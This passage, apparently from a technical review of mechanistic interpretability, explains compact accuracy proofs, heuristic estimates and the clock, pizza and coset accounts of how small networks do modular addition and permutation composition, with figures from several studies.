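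The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for interactions. A strong penalty raised the share of the strongest feature to about 80 per cent, but also increased the error in describing the model's internal states by about 20 per cent. With a weaker penalty, keeping only the strongest feature for each hidden unit preserved 63 per cent of the full feature set's performance in the layer tested, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty.

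The method can prove a non-vacuous bound for a single hidden layer, but its bounds for whole models are still vacuous, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* presents the measure of interaction as its main result. Its theorem concerns the loss on a given dataset, so even a tight bound would not cover inputs outside that dataset. More detailed explanations can tighten the bound. An earlier study of networks trained on group operations used one to get a tighter bound from a proof of the same length.

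### Heuristic arguments instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has argued for a weaker standard than proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated unless they have a reason to think otherwise. For two uncertain quantities X and Y, this means estimating the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. If someone later points out a connection between X and Y, the estimate changes. A proof, by contrast, has to allow for every connection that nobody has ruled out.

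The leftover matrices in the attention scores show the appeal of this approach. The size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sizes of the four leftovers multiply to 1,932, which is the best upper limit a proof can give for the size of their product without further information. If the entries were independent noise, positive and negative terms would mostly cancel. Each of the three multiplications adds up 32 terms per entry, so the cancellation would reduce the typical size by a factor of √32 each time, or about 181 in total, giving an estimate of 1,932/181, or about 10.7. Gross and colleagues report an actual size of about 12, so the heuristic estimate is roughly a tenth too low, while the proved limit is about 160 times the actual size.

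But the estimate is also too low. A proof that used 10.7 as an upper limit would contain a false step, and its accuracy bound could be false too. Christiano and colleagues do not present such estimates as guarantees. They also leave open whether any general method can accept the sound arguments of this kind and reject the misleading ones.

Gross and colleagues suggest typical-case guarantees as one way around compounding errors. They also defend the stricter standard, because a loose bound reveals a gap in the explanation, and they expect bounds to improve as interpretability does. *Interactions between crosscoder features* similarly aims to reduce the errors by describing the layers differently. If the unexplained parts contain undiscovered structure, finding it should tighten the proofs, but if they are noise, a heuristic estimate may be the best that a short calculation can produce.

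A heuristic estimate, even a very accurate one, is not enough to establish an exact claim. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis showed that adding one gate to a correct addition checker can make it fail for a single value of the first number. A reasoner who had not noticed what that gate does could reasonably estimate an error rate close to zero, which would be nearly right even though the claim that the circuit is always correct is false.

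## Establishing which algorithm produces the answers

A proof that a network answers every input correctly does not show how it finds the answers. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. The researchers hard-coded each algorithm as a transformer, then generated 100 variants of each transformer with different designs and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 networks were right at least 96 per cent of the time, so they could not tell the algorithms apart by accuracy.

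The networks' internal states differed between sorting and counting algorithms. Sun and Toneva scored how interchangeable these states were between groups of networks, from 0 (easy to tell apart) to 1 (indistinguishable). The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 among themselves, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms.

Sun and Toneva knew the right classification because they had built the networks. For a trained network, researchers have to infer the algorithm from its logits, weights and response to interventions, and they have sometimes drawn different conclusions about networks trained on the same task.

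### Clock and pizza

Researchers have described two main algorithms for modular addition. One, the Fourier algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, later nicknamed the "clock", adds the angles of the two inputs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues described the other in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They found it in transformers whose attention heads always weight the two inputs equally.

A pizza network first averages the two points on the circle that represent a and b. The average lies on the line through the centre at angle w(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. The hidden layer then doubles the angle to get w(a + b), but the distance remains as a factor. For one frequency, and up to a constant, the two formulas for the logit of answer c are

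clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both formulas peak at the right answer, but in the pizza formula the height of the peak depends on the difference between the inputs. Yip and colleagues studied a network for modulus 59 with key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For the inputs 30 and 3, which differ by 27, the factors that scale the peak at these frequencies are 0.03, 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98, respectively. Frequency 12 contributes almost nothing for this pair, so the network depends on the other three.

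Yip and colleagues used constant attention, the design for which the pizza algorithm was proposed. They then fitted both formulas to the logits. The formulas explained the following fractions of the variance.

| Quantity fitted | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| The network's logits | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| The part of the logits that comes from the absolute value in ReLU | 0.85 | 0.99 |

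The second row, which uses the split of ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2, suggests that the network carries out the pizza algorithm and that something else then makes the logits look like those of the clock algorithm. A researcher who looked only at the first row would conclude that the network uses the clock algorithm.

### The correction from secondary frequencies

Yip and colleagues traced the difference to weak secondary waves in the hidden units. In about 84 per cent of hidden units across their networks, the second-strongest wave has twice the main frequency. Units with a main frequency of 12 have a secondary frequency of 24, and those with a main frequency of 22 have a secondary frequency of 44, which is equivalent to 15 because a cosine wave of frequency k takes the same values as one of frequency 59 − k. The secondary wave's phase is about twice the main phase plus half a turn.

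Replacing the sum over hidden units with an integral, as they did for the main waves, shows that the secondary waves add a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)).

This term is most helpful where the pizza algorithm is weakest. When w(a − b) is half a turn, the pizza factor is 0 and −cos(w(a − b)) is 1. When a = b, the pizza factor is 1 and the correction is −1. If the correction has strength r, the total factor is

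|cos(w(a − b)/2)| − r cos(w(a − b)).

Without the correction, the factor can range from 0 to 1. With r = 0.42, chosen here for illustration, it stays between 0.42 and 0.72. The peak's height then depends much less on a − b, which is why the clock formula fits so well.

The correction can also be rewritten with the product formula for cosines:

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) = −½ cos(w(2a − c)) − ½ cos(w(2b − c)).

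It therefore lowers the logits around the answers 2a and 2b, where the idealised squaring network of He and colleagues has spurious peaks that arise from a similar factor in a − b. Each term on the right depends on only one input, so the x/2 half of ReLU can produce the correction even though it cannot combine a with b. Fitting only the absolute-value half omits the correction and leaves the pizza formula.

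### A universal algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm, the "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem". The ordinary theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder restricts the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only 10 is in both cosets.

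A prime modulus such as 59 has no divisors that could supply these remainders, but waves can restrict the answer more loosely. At frequency 12, adding 5 to a number moves it by only 1/59 of a turn, because 12 × 5 = 60. A wave that peaks at 0 is therefore high at 5 and −5, a little lower at 10 and −10, and positive at 29 numbers in total. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency gives higher scores to a different approximate coset containing the answer, and the network picks the number with the highest total score.

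They also prove that a few frequencies are enough if the logits are sums of equally strong clock waves with frequencies drawn at random. For modulus 113, their theorem implies that four frequencies have at least a 50 per cent chance of giving every pair a margin above 10 per cent of the highest possible score, and six have at least a 95 per cent chance. A modulus ten times larger needs only about two more frequencies.

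To test the idea, they trained networks of one to four layers with many different settings and replaced the first-layer units with fitted waves. In most settings, this did not reduce accuracy. In deeper transformers, some later units also required waves in a + b. For modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

This is good evidence that single-frequency waves are common across designs. It is weaker evidence about which algorithm any one network uses, because the description is meant to leave out how the network combines a and b. If the first-layer units are waves, McCracken and colleagues' theorem already implies that they are active on approximate cosets. A clock and a pizza both fit the description, so confirming it cannot show which of their logit formulas a network uses.

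McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on other groups also use exact or approximate cosets. They did not test this themselves, and they rely partly on earlier work on permutations, where researchers disagree about the role of cosets.

### Two explanations of the permutation networks

A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them. There are 120 permutations, and carrying out two in a row always gives one of the same 120. A network can learn the table of results for all 14,400 pairs much as it learns an addition table, except that the order of the inputs matters.

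Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such networks use representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. Irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones, correspond to single frequencies in modular addition. Their evidence was that each hidden unit's weights are combinations of the matrix entries of one irreducible representation. They did not explain how the ReLU units multiply the matrices.

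In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same task and proposed a different algorithm. They found that a hidden unit's input weights are nearly constant on certain cosets (one coset, for example, is the set of 24 permutations that send position 1 to position 3). They also found that the unit's total input is close to zero when the right answer belongs to a particular coset. An active unit is therefore evidence that the answer is not in that coset, and the network finds the answer by elimination.

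In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on this task and found both regularities in all of them. They argue that each earlier account correctly described individual units but not how the units work together.

In their own account, a representation permutes a small set of vectors. For the most common representation of the five-object permutations, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The resulting algorithm, which can be described without matrices, assigns a fixed number to each of the five positions. The permutation y is carried out first and x second. The network has one hidden unit for each pair of positions j and i, or 25 units in total.

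1. It looks up the number of the position to which y sends j.
2. It looks up the number of the position that x sends to i.
3. It subtracts the first number from the second and replaces a negative result with zero.
4. It lowers the logit of every candidate permutation that sends j to i by this amount, relative to the other candidates.

If the right answer sends j to i, steps 1 and 2 give the same position, so the difference is zero and the right answer never loses points. For a wrong candidate, five units are relevant, one for each j. Their differences before step 3 add up to zero, because each position's number is added once and subtracted once. If the five numbers are all different, the differences cannot all be zero, so at least one is positive and the candidate loses points. For example, with three positions and the numbers 1, 0 and −1, the right answer has a penalty of 0 and the five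 wrong ones have penalties of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2.

This account explains both earlier findings. The result of step 2 depends only on which position x sends to i, so it is the same for all permutations in a coset, and the weights are entries of a single representation. The account also explains why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The smallest set of vectors that the more common one permutes has five members, so it needs 5² = 25 units. The other's smallest set has ten, so it needs 10² = 100.

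### Testing explanations with verifiers

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning them into compact proofs, which use a network's weights to bound its accuracy. Each proof's verifier works in four steps.

1. Use the explanation and the real weights to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find a lower limit for the idealised network's margin on each pair.
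3. Find an upper limit on how much the differences between the two networks could reduce that margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

The real network's answer on those pairs must be right, even if the explanation is false. In Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network has the same margin on every pair, so a single run is enough for step 2.

Their verifier proved an accuracy of at least 50.4 per cent on average over the 100 networks, and at least 95 per cent for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. The verifier for the coset explanation could not prove an accuracy above 0 per cent for any network. Its idealised networks had positive margins, but the possible reductions in those margins were far larger than the margins themselves.

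The bounds averaged 50.4 per cent, but most were close to either 100 or 0 per cent. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found two kinds of deviation from their account. In some networks, the fixed numbers differed between hidden units. In others, units for some pairs of positions were missing. The 55 networks with neither deviation had an average bound of 91.7 per cent, so the other 45 contributed almost nothing to the overall average. Running every pair shows that those 45 networks also answer correctly, so they must use a variation that the account does not cover.

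The failed bounds led the researchers to gaps in their own explanation. But Wu and colleagues warn that a failed bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates an informal description into a calculation may assume worse cases than necessary. The coset account does not specify how strongly a unit responds when the answer lies outside its coset, and it barely constrains the output weights, so the verifier had to assume the worst about both. The 0 per cent result therefore shows that this version of the account is too incomplete to guarantee any answers, although the cosets themselves are real.

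A high bound is much stronger evidence. It proves that the real network is close enough to the idealised one that the remaining differences do not change the answer on the pairs counted in the bound. It does not prove that the two networks are identical, and the same weights can also satisfy other true descriptions, as the two earlier regularities show.

### Interventions with the same result for different algorithms

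Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with interventions, which Wu and colleagues repeated on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only cosets are single numbers and the whole set, so these networks cannot use the coset algorithm. The table shows average accuracies over 128 training runs for each task.

| Change to the network | Addition modulo 53 | Permutations of five objects |
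|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 99.99% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 3.85% | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 99.69% | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 99.88% | 100% |
| Add random noise to the hidden layer | 76.90% | 97.8% |

Every change affects both tasks in the same direction. Swapping the inputs should ruin any permutation network, because the order of permutations matters. It also ruins the addition networks, even though a + b = b + a, because those networks learn separate weights for each input.

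The results for reversed signs and absolute values also have a common explanation. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and in both algorithms the x/2 terms largely cancel out over the hidden units. Reversing both signs does not change |x|, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles the |x|/2 that remains. He and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that adds modulo 23. After training it with ReLU, they replaced ReLU with |x|, x² or x⁴, and it still got every answer right. With x or x³, which have no part that stays the same when x changes sign, its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, roughly the level of guessing.

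The interventions could have counted against the coset account, for example if reversing both signs had destroyed the accuracy. The results offer little support for it, because a different algorithm would produce them too. To choose between two algorithms, a researcher needs a measurement whose result depends on which one the network uses. For the clock and pizza algorithms, one such measurement is how the correct answer's logit varies with a − b.

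Ablation has a similar weakness when researchers use it to select a circuit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one that had 75 per cent of its weights fixed at zero, extracting circuits from each that preserved its predictions. The two networks seemed to share many of their most important attention heads, but many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance. A claim that two networks use the same circuit can thus depend on the rule for comparing circuits, even if each circuit preserves its network's behaviour.

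### Exact theorems about constructed networks

Mathematicians can prove exact identities for networks whose weights they choose. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that a network with two hidden units can add any number of inputs modulo p without error if the units apply a sine instead of ReLU.

It is easy to see how such a network can work. Let S be the ordinary sum of the inputs and w = 2π/p. The first unit computes sin(wS). The second adds a constant quarter turn and computes sin(wS + π/2), which equals cos(wS). The output weights for answer c are sin(wc) and cos(wc), so its logit is

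sin(wS) sin(wc) + cos(wS) cos(wc) = cos(w(S − c)).

This is the clock formula with one frequency, and it holds exactly for every input. The gap between the correct answer's score and the next highest is small, about 0.0015 for modulus 113. A computer can store only an approximation to 2π/113, so even this network, once stored, satisfies the identity only approximately.

Huang and Li also prove limits for ReLU networks that receive only a count of how often each number occurs and have no constant terms. When p is greater than 1, such a network cannot be right for all sums of two inputs and all sums of three. Suppose all the inputs are 1. The counts for three inputs are then 1.5 times those for two, so every logit is 1.5 times as large. The highest logit therefore belongs to the same answer in both cases, but the right answers are different. The proof covers every possible set of weights, so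 it applies to trained networks of this design without any measurement.

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Gromov, for example, gave an exact formula for the weights of a two-layer network that squares its hidden values. According to Yip and colleagues, the evidence that trained networks follow this formula was insufficient, because Gromov showed only that each unit's weights consist roughly of a single frequency. The identity also requires a particular relationship between the phases.

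The same caution applies to theorems about the best possible network. McCracken and colleagues describe earlier proofs that the largest margin for a one-layer network requires every available frequency. Trained one-layer networks that receive one-hot vectors directly use nearly all of them. Networks that also learn an embedding, or have more layers, use only a few, and McCracken and colleagues write that they do not know why.

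Theorems about infinitely wide networks, such as the integral result of Yip and colleagues, have a different limitation, which is that they don't show how close a trained finite network comes to the infinite case. Only a calculation with the network's actual weights can show that.

### Theorems about training

Other theorems describe how training produces waves. He et al. compare the process to a lottery. Each hidden unit starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. A frequency grows faster if its initial waves are stronger and if its output phase is closer to twice its input phase. The leading frequency's advantage increases as it grows, so it eventually dominates the unit. Their main proofs assume small initial weights and a network that squares its hidden values.

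*Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that this analysis splits the weights into waves from the start, which assumes that waves are the right way to describe them. The paper instead derives the waves from the addition table. Increasing a by 1 shifts every answer by 1, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under all such shifts. Each frequency therefore grows almost independently of the others in the equations for early training.

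These equations are approximations for small weights, and the final network also depends on the training settings. In one experiment, the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the network learned all the training answers, including the random ones, and got none of the held-out pairs right. With weight decay of 0.0005, it learned to add and did not learn the random answers, but with 0.001, training did not converge.

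A recent counterexample limits how general any such theorem can be. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) studies a network with a single ReLU unit, trained on the whole addition table without weight decay. Memana proves that, for every prime modulus of at least 5, a unit that is active at the start has a positive probability of not ending up with one frequency.

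In his construction, the unit is active only for the pair (0, 0), and its output weights raise the score of every wrong answer relative to the right one. Training reduces the loss by making the unit less active. After a finite time the unit is inactive for every pair, so training can no longer change it. Its weights then contain all frequencies equally, so each has 1/56 of the total for modulus 113. Starting weights close enough to those in the construction give similar results, so the probability of failure is greater than zero.

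That probability can still be extremely small. With modulus 113 and normally distributed starting weights, the total inputs for the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and so on up to (112, 112) are independent, and each has an even chance of being positive. The construction allows at most one of these 113 inputs to be positive, which has a probability of 114/2¹¹³, or about 1 in 10³². The counterexample refutes "almost surely" but gives no reason to expect this failure in practice.

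In an appendix developed with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, Memana adds a case in which the unit stays active but memorises a single entry of the table. Neither result contradicts He and colleagues, who study networks with many units under other assumptions. A single unit could not learn the whole table anyway. Both constructions depend on ReLU being exactly zero for negative inputs, and the question remains open for smooth alternatives that are always positive.
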